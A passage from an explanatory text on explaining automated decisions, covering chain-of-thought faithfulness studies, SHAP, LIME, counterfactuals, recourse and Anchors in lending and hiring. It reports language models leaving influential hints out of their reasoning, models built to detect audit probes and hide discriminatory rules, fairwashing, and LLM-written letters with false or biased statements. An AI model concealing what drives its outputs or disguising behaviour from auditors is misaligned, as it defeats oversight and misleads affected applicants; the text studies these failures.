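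On average, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The size of the model made little difference, but the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without permission 79.4 per cent of the time, the opinion of a Stanford professor 53.9 per cent of the time, and a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation 35.5 per cent of the time.

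These percentages depend heavily on the method of measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall average from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The newer figures do not prove that models had become more honest, and both studies found many cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

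An applicant would probably see only the final answer, which was even less informative. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The answers' brevity may explain part of the difference, since the prompts asked the models to select one option and not to justify it. An employer that gave applicants only the final answer would still be withholding the more informative reasoning text.

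*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, and real files contain plenty that could act as a hint. Suppose a senior recruiter has written "not convinced" on an application before a language model rates it. The note resembles the professor's opinion, which was missing from the model's reasoning almost half the time. Nobody has shown that this rate carries over to hiring, but an applicant whose explanation covers only her qualifications could not rule out that the note determined her rating.

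### Why a mechanism is not yet a reason

Suppose researchers traced the whole path from a résumé to a low rating and found that it ran through an internal feature for gaps in employment. The applicant would have what Kolářová and Schmude call a descriptive explanation, but not a normative one, which would tell her why an employer should hold a year spent caring for a parent against her. More tracing would not help, because the circuit would be the same whether or not the practice was fair. The borrowers' scorecard has the same limitation, since it openly deducts two points at age 52 but gives no reason for treating a 51-year-old differently.

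A stated reason can fail in the opposite way. When asked about the low rating, the language model might write that the applicant lacks management experience, which would be a sensible reason for an employer to give. But if the gap in employment produced the rating, she could prove ten years of management experience and still get the same result. The employer could prevent this by making the stated reason determine the rating. For instance, it could use the language model only to extract years of management experience, and then award points for them on a published scale. The model might still extract the wrong number, but she could check it against her résumé, and correcting it would change her score.

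## How are explanations of single decisions computed?

A lender that uses an opaque model has no points scale to show applicants, so it has to compute an explanation for each refusal. In all the common methods, a program changes some of the applicant's recorded facts, runs the model on the changed record and notes the new score. The program does not need access to the model's inner workings. The methods differ in which changes the program tries and how it summarizes the results, so they can give quite different explanations of the same refusal.

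The invented lender's model is a good test case because it has only eight possible records, so every calculation can be done by hand. The risk is 5 per cent with none of the three facts, 15 with a late payment (L), 10 with high debt (D), 7 with short employment (S), 35 with L and D, 18 with L and S, 14 with D and S, and 40 with all three. The applicant has all three, and the threshold is 20 per cent.

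### Dividing the score with Shapley values

According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, lenders that use opaque models now explain them almost by default with one of two feature-attribution methods, SHAP or LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players are the applicant's recorded facts, and the payoff is the gap between her score and that of a reference applicant, a real or invented person used for comparison. If the reference applicant has none of the three facts, the gap is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points.

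To divide it, start with the reference applicant's record and add the applicant's facts one at a time. If the late payment comes first, it raises the risk from 5 to 15, or 10 points. If it comes last, it raises the risk from 14 to 40, or 26 points. There is no good reason to prefer one order, so SHAP takes the average over all six:

| Order of adding | L adds | D adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
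| L, D, S | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| L, S, D | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| D, L, S | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| D, S, L | 26 | 5 | 4 |
| S, L, D | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| S, D, L | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| **Average** | **18** | **13.5** | **3.5** |

The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every group T of the other features. v(T) is the model's score for a record that has the applicant's values for the features in T and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the group T comes before i. For the late payment, the possible groups are nothing, D, S, and D with S, and their fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 10/3 + 25/6 + 11/6 + 26/3 = 18, as in the table.

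A late payment and high debt together raise the risk by 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP attributes 7.5 of those points to each. The equal split is a convention, because nothing in the lender's data determines how the extra points should be divided.

Lundberg and Lee defend the convention with a theorem. They show that, among explanations that start from a base value and add one amount per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. First, the base value and the amounts add up to the model's score for the person. Second, a missing feature gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's amount does not fall.

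The theorem does not determine who the reference applicant should be. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has a late payment but no other risk factor, and for whom the model predicts 15 per cent. The gap is now 25 points, of which 21 are attributed to debt, 4 to short employment and none to the late payment, because both people have one. Debt has become the main reason for the refusal, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Whoever picks the reference applicant therefore has some control over the reasons given in the letter.

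Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction as the base value, so the comparison is with a whole population instead of one person. In their definition, the program fills in each feature it has not yet added with values typical of people who share the features already added. Those values are hard to estimate, so a common shortcut is to draw them from other people's records as if the features were independent. If nearly everyone with high debt also has an overdraft, this shortcut runs the model on many invented borrowers with high debt and no overdraft, a combination that few real borrowers have.

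The number of model runs needed doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. Programs therefore estimate the average from a sample or use a faster method designed for a particular kind of model. For a model that only weights its features and adds them up, if the features are independent, each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

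### Fitting a straight line near the applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP appeared. LIME also gives each feature an amount, but computes it differently. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply among people who closely resemble the applicant. The program makes altered copies of her record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving close copies more weight than distant ones. The linear model adds a fixed amount for each fact, and these amounts are the explanation.

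In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, z runs over the altered copies and Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features in the explanation. The weight is w(z) = exp(−distance² / σ²), and σ sets how quickly it falls off with distance. If the distance is the number of altered facts and σ is 1, the applicant's own record has a weight of 1. A record with one fact altered has 0.37, one with two has 0.02, and the record with all three altered has almost none. With each of the eight records used once, the applicant and the three records one change away carry about 97 per cent of the weight.

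Those four records alone are therefore enough to get close to LIME's answer. The linear model has four unknowns, a starting value and an amount for each of the three facts, so it fits the four records exactly. Removing the late payment takes the applicant from 40 to 14, so L gets 26. Removing the debt takes her to 18, so D gets 22, and removing the short employment takes her to 35, so S gets 5.

These amounts add up to 53 points, though her risk is only 35 points higher than that of someone with a clean record. The difference comes from the 15-point surplus for having both a late payment and high debt. LIME removes each of these facts while the other is still there, so both amounts include the whole surplus, whereas SHAP's average also includes orders in which the fact being measured is added before the other. The linear model's starting value is 40 − 53 = −13, which would be the risk of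 an applicant with none of the three facts. A negative risk is impossible, but those four records are all near the applicant, and the fit is not meant to hold so far from her.

The two methods are still closely related. If the fit counted all eight records equally, the amounts would be 18, 13.5 and 3.5, the same as SHAP's, but only because in this table having all three facts adds nothing beyond the effects of the pairs. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make such a fit reproduce the Shapley values for any model. With three features, the six records in between get equal weights, and the line has to pass exactly through the applicant at 40 and the reference applicant at 5.

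Critics object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and that its amounts may not add up to the model's score. But LIME has one advantage for the applicant in this example: its figure of 22 points is how much her risk will fall if she clears her debt and nothing else changes. SHAP's 13.5 is an average over several comparisons and does not correspond to any single change she could make.

Ribeiro and colleagues had developers in mind as much as affected people. In one of their examples, a program that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism got 94 per cent of new messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Anyone who knows the subject can see from such a list that the program will fail on other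 data. An applicant is less able to spot a faulty program, because the features in her letter will usually look sensible.

### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide anything up. The program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets this out as finding the altered record x′ that solves

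min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is her actual record, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far apart the two records are. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with changing the record. In practice the program starts with a small λ and raises it until the new score is close enough to the target.

For the invented lender, let y′ be 20 and let d count the altered facts. With λ at 0.001, leaving the record alone costs 0.001 × 20² = 0.4. Removing the debt costs 1 for the change plus 0.001 × 2² for the remaining miss, or 1.004, so the best answer is to change nothing. With λ at 0.01 the costs are:

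| Altered record | New risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 4.00 |
| Without L | 14% | 1.36 |
| Without D | 18% | 1.04 |
| Without S | 35% | 3.25 |

The program would report the change in debt, which only just gets the loan approved, because the formula ranks changes higher when they bring the score close to the target. Removing the late payment would also get the loan approved, and by a wider margin, so an applicant might reasonably prefer that safer change.

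The choice of distance matters even more when features are numbers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, and then computed what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, the answer included a grade average of −1.6, because grades vary over a smaller range than exam scores and a change of a few points in them looked cheap. The researchers then divided each change by how much the feature typically varies between people, and added up the absolute changes:

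d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. The new answer kept the student's grades the same and set the exam score to 32.4. Using this kind of distance tends to change few features, which keeps the sentence short. It needs adapting for yes-or-no facts, since a fact that most people share has a median deviation of zero.

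For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactual began "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'" or used similar words with 35.8, which is direct evidence that the prediction depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals mentioned only the exam, although the same network had produced their predictions. An applicant therefore cannot assume that the model ignored a factor just because a counterfactual omits it.

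The method treats each feature as if it could change on its own. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because they want people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and a clerk can get one entry wrong without getting another wrong. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may concern a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change, though two would be enough for the invented lender.

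### Turning a changed fact into an action

Recourse needs a narrower search, because it should cover only changes the applicant can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write it as

minimise cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = approve  and  a ∈ A(x)

where a is an action, such as reducing debt by a certain amount, and A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with record x. Nobody can lower her age or undo a doctorate, so A(x) excludes those changes.

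The applicant cannot undo a late payment, so the lender's program drops it from the search. Of the two facts left, only changing the debt would get her the loan, so clearing it is the easiest action that works, however hard it is for her. If she could not reduce the debt at all, no available action would work, and she would have no recourse with this lender while its model stayed the same.

A program can fail to find a workable change even when one exists. For models that add up weighted features, Ustun and colleagues use an optimisation method that either finds the easiest workable change or proves that there is none, in under a tenth of a second in their tests. The proof does not apply to models that combine features in more complicated ways. For those, a program can still fit a linear model near the applicant, as LIME does, and search that for a change, but failing to find one would not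 prove that none exists.

The difficulty of an action for a person is hard to measure. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring how far she would have to move in the ranking of the population. A value of 0.25, for instance, means that every workable plan requires her to move at least 25 percentiles on some feature. By default, this measure assumes that climbing 25 percentiles in income is as hard as climbing 25 percentiles in number of credit cards, though an expert can adjust that assumption.

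Ustun and colleagues used the measure to check credit models as well as to advise people. With data on 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained several versions of a model, each pushed harder than the last to use few features. The error rate barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some customers lost recourse altogether because of a feature recording whether they had ever defaulted, which can never change back. The researchers point out that a lender could record recent defaults instead. In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded borrowers under 35 and applied it to the whole population. The median young adult it rejected would have had to move 66 percentiles on some feature, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

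The customer refused by the most accurate credit-card model could have won approval by raising the latest payment from $0 to $790. Ustun and colleagues would list such options in the refusal letter. They warn that a person who follows the list may still be refused if she unknowingly changes a feature that isn't on it.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this search still treats facts about a person as independent, when acting to change one can also change others. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has only $200,000 by this measure. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise of $10,000, rather than $25,000, is enough, because it also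 adds $3,000 to her savings ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000).

Some methods search over interventions, meaning actions the applicant could take, instead of altered records. The program needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to the others. It uses the applicant's record to work out her personal circumstances, such as savings that her salary does not explain. Then it recalculates every feature the action would change and checks whether the lender would approve the resulting record.

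The same thing could happen with the invented lender. A counterfactual search would show the applicant that staying in her job doesn't help. But if another year of wages lets her clear the debt, staying changes both facts, and she ends up at 15 per cent with only the late payment left. Side effects can also hurt a person's chances, when an action that improves one feature makes another worse.

Karimi and colleagues tried their method on the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be 38, while their method suggested that he apply a year later for $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models turned down, the older approach proposed changes that took on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures depend on how effort is measured. In the savings example, the chosen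 measure rates a $10,000 raise as about half as hard as saving another $5,000, and many people would disagree. The figures also depend on having the right causal equations, and Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out partly because accurate ones are difficult to build. A lender may know that savings rise with salary but not by how much for a particular applicant.

### Finding the facts that settle the decision

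Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, looks for facts that are enough to fix the outcome. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule A that is true of the applicant and for which

P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95

where f now stands for the decision and z is a record drawn at random with the facts in A held fixed. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and 0.95 is the level they use. Among rules that meet it, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of all records that the rule applies to.

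The search builds the rule one fact at a time. If the invented lender's eight records are equally common, the empty rule has a precision of 25 per cent, because the lender refuses two of the eight. Fixing L leaves four records, of which the lender refuses two, so precision rises to 50 per cent. Fixing D instead gives the same result, while fixing S leaves precision at 25 per cent. The program keeps either L or D, in this case L, and tries adding a second fact. Adding S leaves precision at 50 per cent, but adding D raises it to 100 per cent, because the lender refuses applicants with both L and D whether or not their employment is short. The anchor is therefore "late payment and high debt", and it covers a quarter of the records.

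With a real model, the program cannot list every record, so it estimates precision from samples. It draws more samples for the rules that look most promising and stops once the samples give enough confidence that one of them meets the level. This takes many runs of the model for each applicant. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes saving time by reusing and adapting rules found for earlier cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. For one borrower, the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough by itself to determine the prediction. For another, whose score was between 649 and 699, the score alone was not enough, but the model reliably predicted a good loan when the amount was also between $5,400 and $10,000.

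Anchors was developed to address a weakness in LIME. In a film review with the words "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applies that weight to "not good" will get the wrong answer. The invented lender's letters could cause the same mistake. Someone who reads that a late payment is worth 26 points may add them to a clean applicant's 5 per cent and expect a refusal at 31 per cent, but the lender would put that applicant at 15 per cent and approve the loan. An anchor states whom it applies to, so it does not encourage this mistake. But it does not show what would happen if one of its facts were removed. In the lender's case, removing either fact would win the applicant the loan. In the public-housing case, excess assets and a suitable home each barred the family, so either fact would be an anchor by itself, but removing it would change nothing.

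### What fits in one sentence of a letter

Each result can become a sentence that an applicant could read:

| Method | Sentence in the letter | What the sentence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Compared with an applicant who has none of these marks, your late payment added 18 points to your risk, your high debt 13.5 and your short employment 3.5. | What would happen if one of them changed |
| LIME | For someone with your record, the late payment makes a difference of 26 points, the high debt 22 and the short employment 5. | What would happen if two of them changed |
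| Counterfactual | If your debt had not been high, we would have approved your loan. | That the late payment mattered just as much to the outcome |
| Recourse | If you pay down your debt and nothing else changes, we will approve your next application. | Any entry she cannot change, even a false one |
| Anchors | We refuse anyone who has both a late payment and high debt. | Whether removing one of them is enough |

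All five are accurate, but the SHAP sentence is the easiest to misuse. An applicant who knows her score and the threshold may subtract the 13.5 points for debt from 40, get 26.5 and conclude that paying off the debt would not help. She may also subtract the 18 points for the late payment, get 22 and decide that the late payment isn't worth disputing. Both conclusions are wrong, because either change alone would get her the loan. Subtracting LIME's amounts gives the right answer for each single change, at least in this table, but gives an impossible risk of −8 per cent for both changes together.

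Only the recourse sentence contains a promise about what will happen when the applicant comes back, and the lender can keep it only if it still uses the same model then. That sentence is also the least useful of the five to an applicant whose file contains someone else's late payment, because the search excluded that entry from the start as unchangeable. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, for such an applicant, LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors can at most reveal that there is an error somewhere among similar records, but not that the error is in hers.

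Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives similar examples for a 55-year-old man whom a bank turns down. An attribution might be that his age contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection, and a counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved him at 50 or younger. A recourse explanation might be a suggestion that he cancel his credit cards. Górski finds all of these inadequate by themselves because none gives a legal justification for the refusal. The examples support this, since the first two don't explain why a bank is allowed to consider his age, and the third would leave him unaware that it did.

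For the invented lender, the best letter combines two methods: "We refuse anyone who has both a late payment and high debt. If you had only one of these, we would have approved you." The applicant can see what led to the refusal, which debt to pay and which entry to check, and she has no percentages to misread. A model with thirty features may not allow such a short explanation. The lender would then have to choose which facts to leave out, and it should probably keep those she can change or dispute.

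### Having a language model write the letter

Few applicants would know how to use a list of SHAP values, and rewriting the list as prose with a language model does not always make it clearer. In an example in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), an applicant receives an explanation that her credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision", but she would still need to know what −0.35 means.

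Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a more careful design. They trained models on four public datasets and took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each. An unfavourable prediction meant a refused loan in German Credit, and a denied promotion, compulsory remedial classes or rejection by a law school in the others. Five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then wrote an explanation for each person. The prompt described the data, explained SHAP values, gave the person's record next to the averages for accepted people, listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, and set rules for content and style.

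In one of the resulting letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a loan applicant that the length of the loan had counted most against the application. At 48 months, the loan was "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The comparison makes the reason easy to understand, but it comes from the averages in the prompt, not from the SHAP value. An applicant could easily conclude that 18 months would have been short enough, but nobody had computed whether it would have been.

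The researchers mainly studied whether the letters were equally good for different social groups, and they found significant differences in all four datasets and with all five language models. Some differences came from plausible but false statements, which tended to appear when a record contained certain values that were more common in some groups than in others. Other differences appeared when the prompt disclosed a person's sex, age, race or similar attribute, even though the decision model had not used it. Groups that have historically faced discrimination, or that stereotypes link with worse outcomes, then got less explanation or a more negative tone. Using a more faithful language model removed the first kind of difference, and leaving the attributes out of the prompt removed most of the second, so a lender would need to do both.

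A language model can also misstate whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a system that sent the four most important factors, with their signs, to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, and asked for two or three sentences that named at least three factors and avoided numbers. In one case the researchers checked, the text said that three of the four factors raised the risk, when the attributions showed that they lowered it. An applicant who acted on that text could have made her position worse. This was one case with a small, old model, so it does not show how often current models make the mistake. The researchers link the error to instability in the attributions. Income, for example, raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half, so a writer who relies on general knowledge about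 income will often get the direction wrong.

They conclude that careful instructions are not enough and that someone has to check the finished text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that automates this check. One language model writes the explanation, and another extracts from it the rank, direction and value of each feature. The system compares these with the original SHAP table, and a critic sends any errors back to the writer with instructions for correcting them. This should catch a reversed sign, but it would probably miss an invented reason why a long loan is risky if the numbers were right. Even an accurate letter may not help its reader. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such texts as cues for trust more than aids to a decision.

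For short explanations, a lender may not need a language model. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues used a program to turn each counterfactual into a sentence by inserting the changed facts into a template. The invented lender could produce its two-sentence letter the same way. The letter would sound stiff, but it would misstate the direction of a reason only if there were an error in the underlying calculation.

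## When do computed explanations mislead?

An accurate explanation can still omit the fact an applicant most needs to know. The invented lender's applicant has a late payment, high debt and short employment, and her predicted risk is 40 per cent. When SHAP compares her with a reference applicant who has none of these marks, it attributes 13.5 of the 35 extra points to debt. If the lender instead compares her with someone who already has high debt, whose risk is 10 per cent, the gap is 30 points. The late payment adds 25 points if it is added before short employment and 26 if it is added after, so it gets the average, 25.5. Short employment gets 4.5, and debt gets 0 because both people have high debt. A letter based on these amounts would not mention debt, although paying it down would get her the loan.

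*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official commentary on Regulation B, a US credit rule, suggests comparing an applicant with people whom the lender only just approved, or with all applicants. Even the narrower group leaves the invented lender with a choice. It approves people with a late payment and short employment, at 18 per cent, and people with high debt and short employment, at 14 per cent. The applicant's entire gap is due to her debt if she is compared with someone at 18 per cent, but to her late payment if she is compared with someone at 14 per cent. An average over both kinds of people would depend on how many of each the lender happened to have.

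Recent work mostly confirms the problem rather than solving it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses approved applicants as references, but acknowledges that the Shapley rule doesn't determine which references to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

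An explanation can also change with the way a lender records a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which grouping ages into bands makes age look less important to one applicant's result, though the model is the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested such grouping and found that in some conditions up to 94 per cent of people had a large change in their SHAP amounts with no change in the predicted outcome. The top-ranked feature was more stable than the amounts, so a letter that names the main reason is probably safer than one that prints the amounts as points.

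### Different methods, different reasons

SHAP and LIME assign different amounts to the applicant's debt, 13.5 and 22, but both rank her late payment first. With real data, even the order can differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

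The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features. On photographs, though, LIME and SHAP ranked features very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

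In a separate survey, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the result matched their intuition. Fourteen had encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The reason an applicant receives may therefore depend on which software an employee prefers.

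Two methods can disagree without either having failed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. The lender's two figures for debt differ for the same reason. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies interactions and correlations between features as two sources of disagreement, and reduces it by dividing people into groups in which these matter less.

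The invented lender could split its applicants by whether they have a late payment. Among those with one, high debt adds 20 or 22 points depending on employment, so SHAP would give it 21 and LIME about 22. The two methods would then nearly agree, but the late payment could no longer appear as a reason, because everyone in the comparison has one.

Agreement between explanation methods is useful for deciding which cases need a closer look, as *XALIGN* (2026) proposes. But it is weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because similar methods can make the same mistake.

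Changing the model often changes the explanation, even when the decision stays the same. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about a person. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features. In one example, sex was among the top three in a simple weighted model but not in a model made of decision trees. An auditor who read only the explanation from the decision-tree model would have had no reason to ask about sex.

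*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking without ties can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Suppose one accurate model relies mostly on debt and another on overdrafts. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The lender could avoid this problem by reporting the two features as tied, which would at least tell the applicant that the data do not separate them.

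### Hiding what a model does

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest institution could make explanations mislead on purpose. Both methods run the model on altered records, many of which resemble no real person. The researchers built models that used only race or sex to decide about real records, but switched to a harmless rule when a built-in detector recognised an altered one. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly described the harmless rule instead of the one applied to real people.

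The test used COMPAS records, data on crime in 1,994 American communities, and German Credit. When the disguise was a single harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91 per cent in German Credit. The disguise misled SHAP somewhat less often, removing race or sex from first place in 84 per cent of COMPAS cases, 100 per cent of the communities and 85 per cent of German Credit cases. When the harmless rule combined two features, SHAP's rates fell to 67 per cent for COMPAS and 71 per cent for the communities.

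The deception also had limits. The models disguised against SHAP matched the original discriminatory decisions in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, while those disguised against LIME always matched. A disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP, and every disguise needed a reasonably accurate detector. The invented lender could not use this trick if it had real applicants with each of its eight possible records, since no altered record would look artificial. A lender using thirty features would not have this problem, because most possible records would match no real applicant.

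*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor may not need a better explanation method. The disguised models still based their decisions about real people on race or sex, so comparing those decisions across groups would reveal the bias.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, described a way to deceive people that leaves the model alone. An institution can fit many simple models to its opaque one and publish the most flattering. The researchers' program looked for short lists of rules that minimise

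(1 − β) × disagreement with the opaque model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a higher β gives more weight to looking fair. They tried it on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people who were to receive the explanation, the model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rules agreed with the model for 90.8 per cent of these people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On criminal records, the program reduced a racial gap from 17 points to 8, but agreement was only 74.8 per cent.

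The program worked even better for individual complaints. The researchers tested it on every woman whom the model had put in the lower income group and for whom there was a gap of more than 5 points among the people most like her. For each woman, the program found rules that gave her the same result and had no gap among those people.

Rudin's objection that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere is especially serious here, because the institution can choose where. The published rules fitted slightly less well for people outside the original group, which might have helped expose the deception. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that rules that made decisions look fair could also rationalise later decisions about other people, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

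An institution may not need a special program to mislead people with counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with double the income, but leave out that she would also have got it if she belonged to the favoured group.

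### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Even an accurate attribution may not show an applicant whether raising or lowering a feature would help her. Suppose a model predicts risk from a single feature, the amount of debt in dollars. The average applicant's predicted risk is 20 per cent, and this applicant's is 40. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference, so debt gets 20 percentage points. It would get the same 20 points even if, because of some oddity in the model, paying off $1,000 would raise her predicted risk.

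*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The result covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The amounts must add up in this way, and when features do not interact, each feature's amount must depend only on that feature's effect.

Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be her worst-case chance of being right when it would raise the score, and specificity her worst-case chance of being right when it would lower it. Then

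sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The proof shows that for any amount and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. A designer can leave the model unchanged near her and alter it far away until the attribution reaches the desired amount. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to her next payment and still give debt the same share.

The theorem assumes that the feature takes many values, that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes she is considering, and that the type of model is flexible enough to take any shape made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't cover the invented lender's table, whose features are yes or no, or models that just weight features and add them up. A lender could also require that predicted risk never fall as debt rises, and would then know the direction of debt's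 effect without any attribution.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work better on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still contain no information beyond the prediction.

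In lending, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measured how often attributions included something useful. On a dataset of home-equity credit, 92.7 per cent of LIME's explanations and 77.3 per cent of SHAP's included no feature that the person could have changed, by itself, to get approved. Some of this may have been unavoidable, since only 41 per cent of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature. The paper proposes scoring each feature by how often changing it leads to approval. Explanations built this way included only features that could get the person approved if changed.

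Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the person wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to detect whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten features. A lender that owns the model can often answer an applicant's question with far fewer runs, because the applicant is asking about particular changes to one record.

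### What a counterfactual takes for granted

Running the model on a changed record reliably shows what the model would output, but the applicant has to make the change in her own life. Barocas and colleagues examine what has to be true for that result to help her. Their criticism applies to both counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American lenders have long had to give, because both mention a few features and omit the rest.

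One assumption is that a changed feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean working longer hours, asking for a raise or finding another job. These actions also affect other features, which violates a second assumption, that the applicant can change one feature and keep the rest constant. If the lender also counts length of employment, someone who finds a better-paid job resets that count to zero and may be refused despite the higher income. Someone who waits for a raise improves on both features and may need less than $5,000. The causal methods of Karimi and colleagues are designed to account for such side effects, but they cannot help an applicant who unknowingly changes something the letter didn't mention, a risk that Ustun and colleagues warn about.

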